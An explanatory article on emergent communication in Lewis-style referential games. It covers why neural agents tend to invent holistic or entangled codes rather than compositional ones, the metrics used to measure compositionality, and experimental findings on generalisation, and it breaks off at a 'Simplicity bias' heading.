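# Why agents in referential games often invent holistic codes instead of compositional ones

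## The signalling game and the two kinds of code

A referential game is a cooperative game for two players who start without a common language. The sender sees an object and describes it with a signal it invents. The receiver must use the signal to identify the object, and both players get the same reward. Philosophers and linguists use these games to study how signals acquire meaning. For about ten years, computer scientists have also had neural networks play them, starting from random weights, in a field called emergent communication.

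Suppose the objects differ in colour and shape. Two networks can do equally well with separate words for features such as red and circle or with one arbitrary label per object. A person would expect the first kind of code, since human languages mostly work that way. Since Kottur and colleagues reported in 2017 that natural language does not emerge "naturally" between such agents, researchers have been asking why the agents so often develop other kinds of code.

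### One round of the game

The game comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) addressed an old puzzle. Words have their meanings by convention, and a convention looks like an agreement, but people need words to reach an agreement. In *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, Huttegger (2007) traces this puzzle to Quine and finds a similar argument in Rousseau. Lewis answered that a convention can also arise from repeated interactions without anyone proposing it.

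In the smallest version of the signalling game, which *Convention for One* (2026) restates, the world is in one of two states, the sender has two signals, and the receiver has two acts, one right for each state. The state is picked at random. The sender sees it and sends a signal, and the receiver sees only the signal and then acts. Both players get 1 if the act is right for the state and 0 otherwise. It does not matter which signal goes with which state, as long as both players pair them the same way.

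Huttegger works through all the combinations of sender and receiver strategies. A sender strategy fixes a signal for each state and a receiver strategy fixes an act for each signal, so each player has four strategies. If the states are equally likely, the average payoff is 1 when the sender gives each state its own signal and the receiver responds to each signal with the right act for that state. It is 0 when the sender does the same but the receiver matches each signal with the wrong act. In every other combination, the sender ignores the state or the receiver ignores the signal, or both, and the pair is right half the time. Lewis called the perfect combinations signalling systems, and this game has two of them. Using one signal for several states is called pooling.

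Experiments with neural agents keep these rules but use more objects and signals. Four objects are enough to show most of what matters: a red square, a red circle, a green square and a green circle. They vary in two attributes, colour and shape, each with two values. Each message is two symbols long, and each symbol is either a or b, so the channel size, or number of distinct messages, is 2 × 2 = 4. In one round, the red circle might be chosen at random. The sender sees it and sends ba, and the receiver has to identify the object from that message.

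The receiver's task depends on the version of the game. In a discrimination game, the receiver picks the target from a set of candidates. In a reconstruction game, it sees no candidates and must state every attribute of the target from the message alone. *ELCC* (2024), a collection of emergent-language data, likens the discrimination game to a multiple-choice question and the reconstruction game to the decoder of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. A quick, incomplete literature search done for that collection found 43 papers using minor variations on Lewis's game. The term "referential game" usually covers both versions, but Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) reserve it for the discrimination game in their survey of the field, *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*.

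*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) defines both versions of the game formally. In each, the sender describes an object x with a message S(x). In the discrimination game, the receiver gets S(x) and d candidates, made up of the target x at a random position t and d − 1 independently drawn distractors. It assigns a probability to each position, and the loss (the quantity to be minimised in training) is −log P(t), averaged over sets of candidates. In the reconstruction game, the receiver turns the message into an object R(S(x)), and the loss is the squared distance ‖R(S(x)) − x‖², so a reconstruction closer to x has a lower loss. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020), the receiver gives a probability for every value of every attribute, and a round succeeds only if every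 attribute is right.

In all of these variations, the reward does not depend on a message's internal structure. With an all-or-nothing payoff, the pair earns 1 on object x exactly when R(S(x)) = x. If no two objects share a message, the receiver can invert the sender's mapping, so the equation holds for every object. Huttegger states that, in games with as many signals as states, a sender strategy can form part of a signalling system if and only if it is one-to-one. With four objects and four messages, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such codes, and all of them earn the full reward. They also earn it in discrimination games, since a receiver that knows the object can find it in any line-up.

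Pooling is what lowers reward, by an amount that depends on the game. Suppose the four objects are equally likely, and the sender uses aa for both red objects and a separate message for each green one. In the reconstruction game, the receiver has to guess whenever it gets aa, so the pair succeeds in three rounds out of four. In general, the best possible score in this game with equally likely objects is the number of messages in use divided by the number of objects. In a discrimination game with one distractor, drawn at random from the other three objects, the receiver has to guess only when the target and distractor are both red. That happens in one round out of six, and half of those guesses are right, so the pair succeeds in 11 rounds out of 12.

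A one-to-one code is also hard to leave. Huttegger shows that the signalling systems are exactly the strict Nash equilibria of the game, meaning that a player who changes strategy alone always does worse. Two agents that have settled on an awkward code would have to change together to reach a neater one. They also have no reason to prefer one signalling system to another, because the payoffs are the same. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls this the "curse of symmetry". Lewis thought that some signals might stand out by themselves, such as a scarecrow placed chest-deep in quicksand to warn people of it, but symbols like a and b do not stand out in this way. On Skyrms's account, as *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) summarises it, meaning arises when the players drift into one of the equally good systems and the symmetry breaks.

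### How neural agents learn to play

A neural sender turns its input into a probability for each possible symbol, samples a symbol, feeds it back in, and samples the next. A neural receiver takes the message as input and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Both networks behave at random at first. Training consists of many rounds, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights of both networks after each batch of rounds.

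Discrete messages make the agents harder to train. Neural networks usually learn by propagating an error backwards through smooth operations, but choosing a symbol is not smooth, because a tiny change in a weight either leaves the symbol unchanged or replaces it with another. There are two common ways around this problem.

REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, does not try to trace the error through the message at all. The sender learns only from the reward. Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, write the gradient of its loss as

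−E[ ∇ log π(m | x) · R ],

where π(m | x) is the probability of sending message m for object x and R is the reward, 1 or 0. If the sender said ba for the red circle and the receiver got it right, the update makes ba more likely for the red circle next time. If the receiver got it wrong, R is 0 and this formula changes nothing. Most experimenters therefore subtract the average reward from R, which steadies the learning and also lets a failure push the probability of that message down. The receiver's answer is an ordinary prediction with a known right answer, so Chaabouni and colleagues use REINFORCE for the sender only and train the receiver by normal backpropagation. They also add a term that keeps the sender's choices varied, so that it goes on exploring.

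Gumbel-Softmax instead replaces the hard choice of a symbol with a smooth, slightly noisy approximation. In the common "straight-through" form, the receiver still gets a discrete symbol, but the learning algorithm computes its updates as if the symbol were the smooth approximation, so it can use the receiver's error to adjust the sender's weights. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) used this method to train agents on whole sequences of symbols, when many people thought such models too hard to train. Gumbel-Softmax is quicker and more stable than REINFORCE, but less like animal communication, because the sender learns exactly how the receiver went wrong, "as if they were mentally connected", in the words of Rita and colleagues. Of the 34 studies that Bailey and colleagues tabulate by training method, I count 16 that use straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, 11 that use REINFORCE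 and four that use the hybrid.

The reward may be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the log-probability that the receiver gave to the right answer. *Emergent Communication* (2022) analyses both. Rita and colleagues advise against rewarding agents directly for compositional messages, because any resulting structure would come from the experimenter's choice of reward rather than from the task.

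### Compositional, holistic and entangled codes

Here are two of the 24 one-to-one codes for the four objects, both taken from *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* (Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues, 2021).

| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| red square | aa | aa |
| red circle | ba | bb |
| green square | ab | ab |
| green circle | bb | ba |

Code A is compositional because parts of each message stand for parts of its meaning. The first symbol gives the shape (a for square, b for circle) and the second gives the colour (a for red, b for green). A receiver that had seen only the first three objects could work out what bb means. Generalisation is success on combinations that never occurred in training. It is the main practical reason for wanting a compositional code, although Chaabouni and colleagues found that codes can generalise without being compositional.

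In a holistic code, each message stands for a whole object, and the parts of the message mean nothing by themselves. The simplest example is a channel with four symbols and one-symbol messages, where a stands for the red square, b for the red circle, c for the green square, and d for the green circle. Someone who knows three of these labels can work out the fourth only by elimination.

Code B is code A with the messages for the two circles swapped, and it earns the same reward. Its first symbol still gives the shape, but its second symbol alone gives neither attribute, since a appears with the red square and the green circle, and b with the other two objects. The colour depends on both symbols together. If they are the same the object is red, and if they differ it is green. A code like this is entangled. It has regularities, which may even extend to new objects, but its symbols do not each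 stand for one attribute value. Suppose a receiver has seen only the first three objects and now gets ba. If it reads the symbols one at a time, it will get the circle right but probably guess red, because the only a it has seen in second place belonged to a red object. If it has learned to compare the two symbols, it will answer correctly.

(The word has a second use in the literature. In work by Korbak and colleagues that Bailey and colleagues describe, a highly "entangled" language is one whose messages a learner has to memorise whole, which comes close to what holistic means here.)

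### Measuring how compositional a code is

With four objects anyone can see the structure by looking at the table. With thousands of objects researchers need a score, and the most popular is topographic similarity. The idea is that in a compositional code similar objects should get similar messages. For every pair of objects x and y, take the distance between the objects and the distance between their messages, then correlate the two lists:

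topographic similarity = ρ( d(x, y), d(S(x), S(y)) ), over all pairs x, y.

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, whose maximum is 1. The distance between objects can be the number of attributes on which they differ, and the distance between messages is usually the number of single-symbol edits that turn one into the other. For codes A and B the distances come out like this:

| Pair | Objects | Code A | Code B |
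|---|---|---|---|
| red square, red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red square, green square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red square, green circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red circle, green square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red circle, green circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| green square, green circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For code A, the message distances match the object distances line by line, so the correlation is 1. For code B, each column has a mean of 4/3, the products of the deviations sum to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each column sum to 4/3. The correlation is therefore −2/3 divided by 4/3, or −0.5. Ranking the distances first gives the same result, because there are only two distinct distances. The score is negative because objects of the same colour have the most different messages.

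Positional disentanglement, which Chaabouni and colleagues introduced, looks for something more specific, namely whether each position in the message carries information about one attribute only. For a message of length L,

positional disentanglement = (1/L) · Σⱼ [ I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂) ] / H(sⱼ).

In this formula, sⱼ is the symbol in position j, and H(sⱼ) is its entropy, which measures how much it varies, in bits. I is mutual information, the number of bits the symbol gives about an attribute. The symbol gives the most information about attribute a₁ and the second most about a₂. In code A, the first symbol carries one bit about shape and none about colour, and its entropy is one bit, so it contributes (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The second symbol carries one bit about colour and none about shape, so it also contributes 1, and the average is 1. In code B, the first symbol again contributes 1. The second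 carries no information about either attribute taken alone, so it contributes 0, and the average is 0.5.

Code B looks worse than unstructured on one measure and half compositional on the other. The 0.5 describes it better, because one of its two symbols works exactly as it does in code A. No one-to-one code in this game can be wholly holistic. Each position has to split the four objects into two pairs, which it can do only by colour, by shape, or crosswise, as the second symbol of code B does. The two positions must use different splits, or some objects would share a message, so at least one position always encodes colour or shape. Of the 24 codes, the eight that use both colour and shape score 1 on both measures, and the other 16 score −0.5 and 0.5, like code B.

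In larger games the scores vary more widely, and even a random code can score above zero. Kuciński and colleagues calculate that a random one-to-one code with two-symbol messages and a five-symbol alphabet has an expected topographic similarity of up to about 0.2, so a score at that level is not evidence of structure.

The choice of measure can reverse which of two codes scores higher. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement, also from Chaabouni and colleagues, applies the same formula to how often each symbol occurs in a message, regardless of position. On this measure code A scores 0 and code B scores 1/3, because in code A the symbol a means both square and red, and only its position distinguishes them. Chaabouni and colleagues built three miniature codes to show such differences, each with two four-valued attributes and three-symbol messages. Miniature code 1 uses two positions for one attribute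 and the third for the other. Miniature code 2 does roughly the same with a few irregularities. In miniature code 3, every symbol has a fixed meaning but can appear in different positions.

| Code | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | Bag-of-symbols disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Code B | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Miniature code 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Miniature code 2 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
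| Miniature code 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1 |

The measures also diverge outside contrived examples. Across all the successful codes that the trained agents developed, topographic similarity had a correlation of only 0.08 with positional disentanglement and 0.38 with bag-of-symbols disentanglement. The correlation between the two disentanglement scores was 0.31. A report that some agents' code is "not compositional" therefore means little without the measure used and the score.

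Another weakness of topographic similarity is that it penalises common features of human language, such as synonyms, ambiguous words and free word order. Bailey and colleagues give the example of "My dog is large" and "He is big, my hound", which mean nearly the same but share hardly any words. They still recommend the measure, together with tests of generalisation, as the field's standard, partly because most other measures require a full list of the relevant attributes.

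That list is a choice, and Kuciński and colleagues observe that code B is perfectly compositional if the objects are described differently. If we keep shape but replace colour with an attribute that groups the red square with the green circle and the red circle with the green square, the first symbol of code B gives one attribute and the second gives the other. Code B then scores 1 on both topographic similarity and positional disentanglement, while code A drops to −0.5 and 0.5 respectively.

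## What codes trained agents invent

A receiver that gets an unfamiliar message in a holistic code can only guess what it means. Generalisation is therefore a good test for such codes. If two agents can communicate about thousands of objects they never saw in training, their code is not holistic, however low its topographic similarity. Chaabouni and colleagues applied this test on a large scale in 2020. Their reconstruction game had two to four attributes and 4 to 100 values per attribute, giving sets of 25 to 10,000 objects. Each agent was a GRU, a recurrent network that processes a sequence one symbol at a time. For most combinations of object set and channel size, they trained ten pairs of agents, each from different random weights, on 90% of the objects. They then tested the pairs that had reached 99.9% accuracy in training on the other 10%.

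### The number and variety of objects

When objects had two attributes with ten values each, for 100 possible objects, the agents learned the training objects almost perfectly but got none of the new ones right. Smaller networks did no better. With 10,000 possible objects, accuracy on new objects was nearly perfect. Across all settings, the rank correlation between the number of possible objects and accuracy on new ones was 0.86. It made no significant difference whether a set was large because it had many attributes or many values.

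A larger set also provides more training examples, so Chaabouni and colleagues ran a further experiment with the number of examples fixed. They drew 10,000 objects from sets of different sizes, always with two attributes, and again trained on 90% of them. The larger the set, the fewer partners each value has in training. (A partner of red, for instance, is a shape that occurs with it.)

| Values per attribute | Share of all combinations drawn | Average partners per value in training | Test accuracy |
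|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 90 | 92.7% |
| 140 | 51% | 64 | 66.7% |
| 200 | 25% | 45 | 22.8% |

Variety therefore seems to matter as well as quantity. When a value appears in many combinations, the agents have more evidence that it is a separate component. But some of the drop may be due to the experiment also making the coding problem harder. The messages had three symbols from an alphabet of 100, so one position could no longer distinguish all the values of an attribute with 140 or 200 values, and there were too few positions to give each attribute two.

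Either way, failures with small sets of objects, such as the one Kottur and colleagues reported in 2017, are weak evidence of what the same networks would do with large sets.

### Codes that generalise without being compositional

Chaabouni and colleagues found little evidence that agent pairs with more compositional codes generalise better. In each of 141 settings, they tested whether test accuracy correlated with three measures of compositionality, namely topographic similarity, positional disentanglement and bag-of-symbols disentanglement. Only four settings had any significant correlation. Across all 423 tests, seven results were significant at the 1% level, which is close to the four or so false positives expected by chance.

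The test would usually have missed a moderate relationship, though, because with ten pairs in a setting, a rank correlation has to be about 0.8 to be significant at that level. *Emergent Communication*, the 2022 analysis of the game's loss, attributes the lack of correlation to the sender and receiver overfitting to each other.

The range of scores among successful codes is stronger evidence. In the setting with two 100-valued attributes and three-symbol messages, codes with more than 98% test accuracy had positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72, topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64, and bag-of-symbols disentanglement from 0.03 to 0.4. So a code can score close to zero on either disentanglement measure and still work for new objects.

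Codes with high positional disentanglement rarely failed to generalise. Of the codes in the study that scored above 0.5 on this measure, 90% had a test accuracy above 80%. The figure was 50% for bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 11% for topographic similarity. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that compositionality is not necessary for generalisation, but that its strictest form is sufficient.

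Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, also found no correlation between topographic similarity in training and accuracy on new combinations. Their agents played a discrimination game instead of a reconstruction game, and were trained with Gumbel-Softmax instead of REINFORCE. The game used pictures of hearts that varied in position, angle and size.

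Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed two codes from the setting with two 100-valued attributes, both with more than 99% test accuracy. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, a compositional code would need only two symbols per message, one for each attribute, but no pair of agents ever mastered the game with two-symbol messages. The agents that invented these two codes had three symbols per message and used all three.

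The more legible code had a positional disentanglement of 0.70. To find out what each position did, the researchers shuffled the symbols in one or two positions across all the messages and gave the shuffled messages to the trained receiver. Shuffling removes the information in a position but keeps the frequency of each symbol there the same.

| Positions left intact | First attribute right | Second attribute right | Both right |
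|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Second only | 1% | 68% | 0% |
| Third only | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| Second and third | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| First and third | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| First and second | 1% | 100% | 1% |

The third symbol mostly gives the first attribute, and the second symbol mostly gives the second. Neither is quite enough, because the sender uses only 98 different symbols in third place and 96 in second place, so some of them have to stand for more than one value. If the same third symbol stands for both value 12 and value 80 of the first attribute, for example, the receiver can use the first symbol to decide between them. The first symbol is almost useless by itself, but adding it lets the receiver identify either attribute correctly every time instead of most of the time. It is most informative in the messages where the other two symbols are least informative. Chaabouni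 and colleagues call this "leaky disentanglement".

The other code had a positional disentanglement of 0.05. Each of its three positions carries roughly equal amounts of information about both attributes, and when any one of them is shuffled, the receiver gets both attributes right in only 3% to 8% of cases. Order matters too, since accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers rearranged the symbols within each message. The code is so entangled that it can't be read piece by piece, yet it works for about 1,000 objects that the agents had never seen.

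The successful codes regularly had more available messages than objects, though a perfectly compositional code would not have needed the extra ones. For sets of at least 625 objects, the smallest channel that worked had on average 5.9 times as many messages as objects. This figure is rough because Chaabouni and colleagues tried only a few channel sizes. With 10,000 objects, for example, channels of 10,000 and 15,625 messages failed and the next size up, 125,000, succeeded, so the real threshold could be anywhere between those last two sizes.

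### How easily new receivers learn the codes

Compositional codes had one clear advantage in these experiments, which was that new receivers tended to learn them more easily. Chaabouni and colleagues took pairs that generalised well, froze the sender, and trained a new receiver from scratch on its messages. With three-symbol messages and an alphabet of 100 symbols, the correlation between positional disentanglement and the new receiver's learning speed was 0.87. It was 0.71 when the new receiver was a much smaller GRU, and 0.35 when it was a different type of network that processes the whole message at once. For the same three receivers, the correlations with accuracy on unseen objects were 0.80, 0.55 and 0.50. The other two measures of compositionality gave almost the same figures. But with very long messages, of twelve symbols from an alphabet of 50, positional disentanglement had no significant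 correlation with learning speed for any of the three types of receiver.

Does a new receiver learn faster because the code is compositional, or because the code happens to suit the task? Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, separated the two by writing the codes themselves and training only receivers. Their objects had two attributes with 31 values each. In the compositional code, the message simply lists the two values, i₁ and i₂. In the entangled code, the two symbols are their difference and their sum, wrapped round at 31:

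m₁ = (i₁ − i₂) mod 31, m₂ = (i₁ + i₂) mod 31.

The object (5, 3) therefore gets the message 5 3 in the compositional code and 2 8 in the entangled one. A receiver can recover the first attribute from 2 8 by halving the sum of the symbols, and the second by halving their difference, but it needs both symbols for either attribute.

Kharitonov and Baroni then varied what the receiver had to output. The table gives the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, that an LSTM (another kind of recurrent network) needed to reach perfect training accuracy.

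| Required output | Epochs, compositional code | Epochs, entangled code | Test accuracy, compositional code | Test accuracy, entangled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two attribute values | 5.3 | 20.1 | 97% | 8% |
| Their difference and sum | 20.1 | 5.5 | 6% | 97% |
| Other linear combinations of them | 30.0 | 26.6 | 0% | 0% |

The first two tasks gave nearly opposite results. In each, receivers quickly learned whichever code already contained the answer, symbol by symbol, and could apply it to new objects. In another experiment, the objects were points on a plane. One code gave their coordinates on a straight grid, and the other used a grid turned by 45 degrees. Receivers learned both equally well, because the last layer of a typical network can rotate its output as easily as leave it unchanged. Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that researchers should perhaps stop treating compositionality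 as a goal and aim directly for properties such as fast learning and good generalisation.

In the top row of their table, which is the ordinary reconstruction game, the compositional code wins easily. The table therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that the code's advantage depends on the receiver having to report the same attributes that the symbols name. Kuciński and colleagues made the same point about code B, which becomes compositional if one describes the objects differently. A reconstruction game fixes the description by requiring specific attributes as output, but a discrimination game with pictures does not, so compositional codes have no guaranteed advantage in it.

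It is unclear why the handwritten entangled code had a test accuracy of 8%, while the thoroughly entangled code that Chaabouni and colleagues analysed had more than 99%. Part of the reason may be that the trained agents had ten times as many objects. Another likely reason is that the trained sender's code, unlike the handwritten modular sums, developed while the receiver was learning to read it, so this kind of network can decode and extend it.

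### A harder test of generalisation

Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, argued that the usual test is too easy. When 90% of all combinations are in the training set, each of 100 values occurs with about 90 partners, so a new object combines two values that the agents have already seen in many other combinations. A person who learns the word for a new colour from one or two examples can use it for anything of that colour. To test agents on something similar, they kept the game with two 100-valued attributes and three-symbol messages but limited the value 0 to three training objects: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The hard test used the other 196 objects that contain a 0.

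The GRU agents of Chaabouni and colleagues scored 91% on ordinary new objects and 0% on the hard test. Auersperger and Pecina also built agents with an attention mechanism, which lets a network pick out one input symbol at a time and translate it largely independently of the others. These agents scored 98% on ordinary new objects and averaged 42% on the hard test, with large differences between runs.

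Most runs scored near 0%, just below 50% or just below 100%, depending on whether the agents could handle a 0 in neither attribute, one or both. A pair of agents that failed on a 0 in one attribute always replaced it with the same wrong value, whatever the other attribute was.

No pair with low scores for both positional disentanglement and topographic similarity did well on the hard test, and many pairs with fairly high scores failed it. Auersperger and Pecina therefore concluded that compositionality is "necessary but not sufficient" for good generalisation, the reverse of what Chaabouni and colleagues had found.

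The word "necessary" may be too strong. All the successful pairs had attention, which also raised average positional disentanglement from 0.32 to 0.71, so attention may have caused both the higher scores and the success. The two studies also measured different things, as Chaabouni and colleagues scored the messages for training objects, while Auersperger and Pecina scored the messages for the hard test objects.

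Receivers can also fail this test when the code is perfectly regular. Auersperger and Pecina trained standard GRU receivers on a handwritten code of this kind, and the receivers averaged only 44% on objects with a 0. Reducing the hidden layer from 500 units to 100 raised this to 81%. Auersperger and Pecina accept that one or two examples may be too few for a neural network to learn what a symbol means.

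The two findings are compatible if the need for compositionality depends on how much of the object set the training covers. When training pairs each value with 90 others, a network can learn an entangled code well enough to handle the missing combinations. If each value appears with only two others, the network has little basis for handling new combinations unless symbols keep their meaning in them. On this reading, the dispute is mostly about which kind of generalisation matters, and the usual random split tests the easier kind.

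### Structure that low scores can hide

A code may also score low on compositionality because the measure is flawed. In *Information Structure in Mappings* (a 2025 thesis that reprints a 2023 paper with Kenny Smith), Conklin argues that the popular measures track regularity, and that a code can be compositional without being very regular. English has irregular forms such as "went", which expresses an action and a tense at once, but its speakers still build new sentences from familiar parts.

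Conklin's agents described 15,625 simple sentences, such as "Ollie loves Osgood", in messages of up to six letters. Their accuracy averaged about 97% to 98% on ordinary new sentences and 73% to 82% on combinations chosen to be unlike those in training. Yet their average positional disentanglement was 0.08 to 0.24, depending on the size of the networks. Conklin also scored the codes for synonymy, ambiguity, free word order and entanglement. On the combined scale, a perfectly regular code scores 0.03 and a random one 0.99. The agents' codes averaged 0.50 to 0.69. Even one of the more irregular codes had a loose word order, with verbs mostly at the start, subjects in the middle and objects at the end.

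Early in training, the more regular codes generalised better. Later the relationship disappeared, apparently because all the codes had become regular enough for the task. This may be another reason Chaabouni and colleagues, who looked only at fully trained pairs, found so little correlation.

Conklin concludes that every run produced a compositional language, but this follows partly from the thesis's definition, which takes generalisation as the sign that a language is compositional. A code whose positions only tend to express one role is still entangled, though the results show that such codes do have structure.

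Most measures of compositionality miss some kinds of regular structure. A blue circle is both blue and a circle, but a good cook is not simply a cook who is also a good person. In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) tried seven measures on nine handwritten codes. One code was compositional in the simple sense, six followed more complicated rules, including the sum-and-difference code of Kharitonov and Baroni, and two had no structure. Most of the measures detected only the simplest of the complicated rules, such as negation, and gave the rest of the six low scores.

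The one exception was tree reconstruction error. To calculate it, a program learns a vector for each attribute value and a rule for combining vectors, then checks how well they reproduce the actual messages. With a linear rule, all six rule-governed codes scored well. With a more flexible rule, the holistic and random codes also scored well. A flexible enough rule can fit any code, so the experimenter has to decide in advance which rules to allow.

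Topographic similarity has further problems. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) finds that it corresponds only loosely to the complexity of artificial grammars, and that different samples from the same grammar get very different scores.

These weaknesses would matter most if trained agents invented the kinds of structure that the measures overlook. Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025) looked for such structure in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*. Most experimenters give agents enough symbols to name every value with a single symbol. Gilberti and colleagues gave agents an alphabet of only eight characters and messages nine characters long, so that most values need a string of characters, as most words need several letters. In some of their games, one attribute had 42 values, like a set of verb roots, and the others had two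 or three, like tense and person.

Strings that recurred often in the messages were, on average, more closely tied to single attributes than individual characters were. Scoring such a code character by character therefore underrates how compositional it is.

The agents also showed signs of fusing attributes, as Spanish does with the ending *-amos*, which expresses first person, plural and present tense together. To detect fusion, Gilberti and colleagues treated two attributes as one and recalculated topographic similarity. In the game with 42 roots, two tenses and three persons, merging tense with person gave the best score in six of the eight codes. This is probably because fusing tense with person requires only one more string than keeping them separate (six instead of five), while fusing the roots with tense would require 84 strings instead of 44.

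Complete fusion lowers topographic similarity a great deal: a handwritten fused code scored 0.24, against 0.63 for a code that kept the attributes separate. Fusion explains much less of the low scores in trained codes. Merging the best pair of attributes raised the score by about 0.04 in one game and not at all, on average, in the game with tense and person. Average topographic similarity ranged from 0.09 to 0.34 across games, and in the games modelled on verbs, almost every code scored below the samples of Spanish and Arabic verbs used for comparison. The measures miss some structure, but correcting for this does not make the codes resemble a human language.

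Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, tried to extract the vocabulary directly. Their program finds the string and meaning that best predict each other, records the pair as a unit, deletes it from the data, and repeats. In five trained codes, the units had an average of 1.01 to 1.55 elementary meanings each, such as a single colour or shape. In a purely holistic code for objects with four attributes, each unit would have four. Topographic similarity was only 0.04 to 0.39 in these codes, and the code with the lowest score had the units closest to a single meaning. That code also had the most synonyms, which lower topographic similarity.

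The size of the vocabularies is evidence against hidden compositionality, even though this result looks like good evidence for it. For objects with four attributes of four values each, the program extracted 223 units. A fully compositional code would need 16 and a holistic one 256. However, many of the 223 units are rare and doubtful, and the program is least accurate on codes with overlapping strings or inseparable meanings, which are the codes that matter here. Boldt and Mortensen say their sample is too small for firm conclusions.

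### Where the word "holistic" fits

"Holistic" is the wrong word for codes that cover large sets of objects. A pair of agents with 99% accuracy on 1,000 new objects cannot be using a list of arbitrary labels, because the list would have no labels for those objects. The codes in these experiments range from ones in which most symbols have a main meaning to ones that nobody has managed to read. All of them are entangled to some degree, and in the largest setting that Chaabouni and colleagues examined, no code came close to the maximum on any measure of compositionality.

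A low compositionality score can also mean that the agents are describing properties the score doesn't cover. *Compositional Properties of Emergent Languages in Deep Learning* (Keresztury and Bruni, 2020) reports on a game in which the receiver had to choose among three images of letters arranged in different ways. The receiver chose correctly about 90% of the time, but a classifier trained on the messages could not identify the letters in the images. Keresztury and Bruni think the agents were describing lower-level visual properties. Such a code could be systematic about those properties and still look holistic to someone who checks it only for letters.

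Codes for small sets of objects are often holistic. The agents with 100 objects behaved exactly as if they had memorised a table. Their failure on new objects does not quite prove that their code was holistic, since Auersperger and Pecina's receivers often failed even with a perfectly regular code. Stronger evidence would be if the agents' code also scored no better than a random one.

A recent case comes closer to meeting both conditions. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two language-model agents invent signals for eight objects, with 27 possible messages. When both agents could consult a shared table of the signals that had worked so far, they reached 83% accuracy, with an average topographic similarity of −0.002. The paper describes the result as a memorised lookup table, which is unsurprising because the agents had only eight objects to remember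 and a table to consult.

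## Why the reward does not favour compositional codes

If messages arrive without errors, a memorised lookup table with a separate message for every object earns the same reward as a compositional code, so the reward does not favour either one. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, build this equality into their model of how codes change, in which playing the game removes ambiguous codes but does not change the average topographic similarity of the rest.

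The tie in reward can't be the whole explanation, because if most one-to-one codes were compositional, most pairs of agents would end up with one by luck. The next step is to count how many one-to-one codes are compositional.

### Counting the codes

If objects have two attributes with four values each, such as four colours and four shapes, and messages have two symbols from an alphabet of four, there are 16 objects and 16 messages. They can be matched one-to-one in 16! ways, which gives about 2.1 × 10¹³ codes. A compositional code uses one position for colour and the other for shape. There are 2 ways to assign the positions, 4! = 24 ways to match symbols to colours, and another 24 ways to match symbols to shapes. So 2 × 24² = 1,152 of the one-to-one codes are compositional, or about one in 18 billion.

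Ren and colleagues give general formulas. With N objects and M messages, the number of one-to-one codes is M!/(M − N)!. If the objects have k attributes with v values each, and messages have L symbols from an alphabet of size V, then

number of compositional codes = L!/(L − k)! · [ V!/(V − v)! ]ᵏ.

The table applies the formulas to objects with two attributes and messages of two symbols.

| Values per attribute | Alphabet | One-to-one codes | Compositional codes | Share |
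|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 24 | 8 | 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 362,880 | 72 | 1 in 5,040 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 1,152 | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 4 | 5 | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 28,800 | 1 in 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 8 | 8 | 1.3 × 10⁸⁹ | 3.3 × 10⁹ | 1 in 3.9 × 10⁷⁹ |

Adding a single spare symbol to the alphabet, as in the fourth row, makes compositional codes about 80,000 times rarer.

The idea is older than this research on neural agents. Ren and colleagues trace it to Brighton (2002), *Compositional syntax from cultural transmission*, as does Guo (2019) in *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication*. Guo's agents had to communicate how many objects of each type were in a set, and they invented codes with no clear compositional structure. Guo suggested that holistic codes had outnumbered compositional ones because the messages were longer than necessary. Shortening the messages did not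 produce a compositional code, but compositional codes were still a tiny share of the possible codes.

The formula counts only perfectly regular codes. Swapping two messages in a compositional code leaves the other 14 unchanged, and there are 120 possible swaps for each of the 1,152 codes. These nearly compositional codes are also rare, making up only one in 150 million codes.

The argument is weak because it assumes that learning picks a code at random. Randomly chosen one-to-one codes would have an average topographic similarity of at most about 0.2 in a game of roughly this size. But agents in a game with 16 kinds of object, described below, averaged 0.79 without any special encouragement to develop compositional codes. Some codes must be easier for neural networks to reach than others.

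### Simplicity bias

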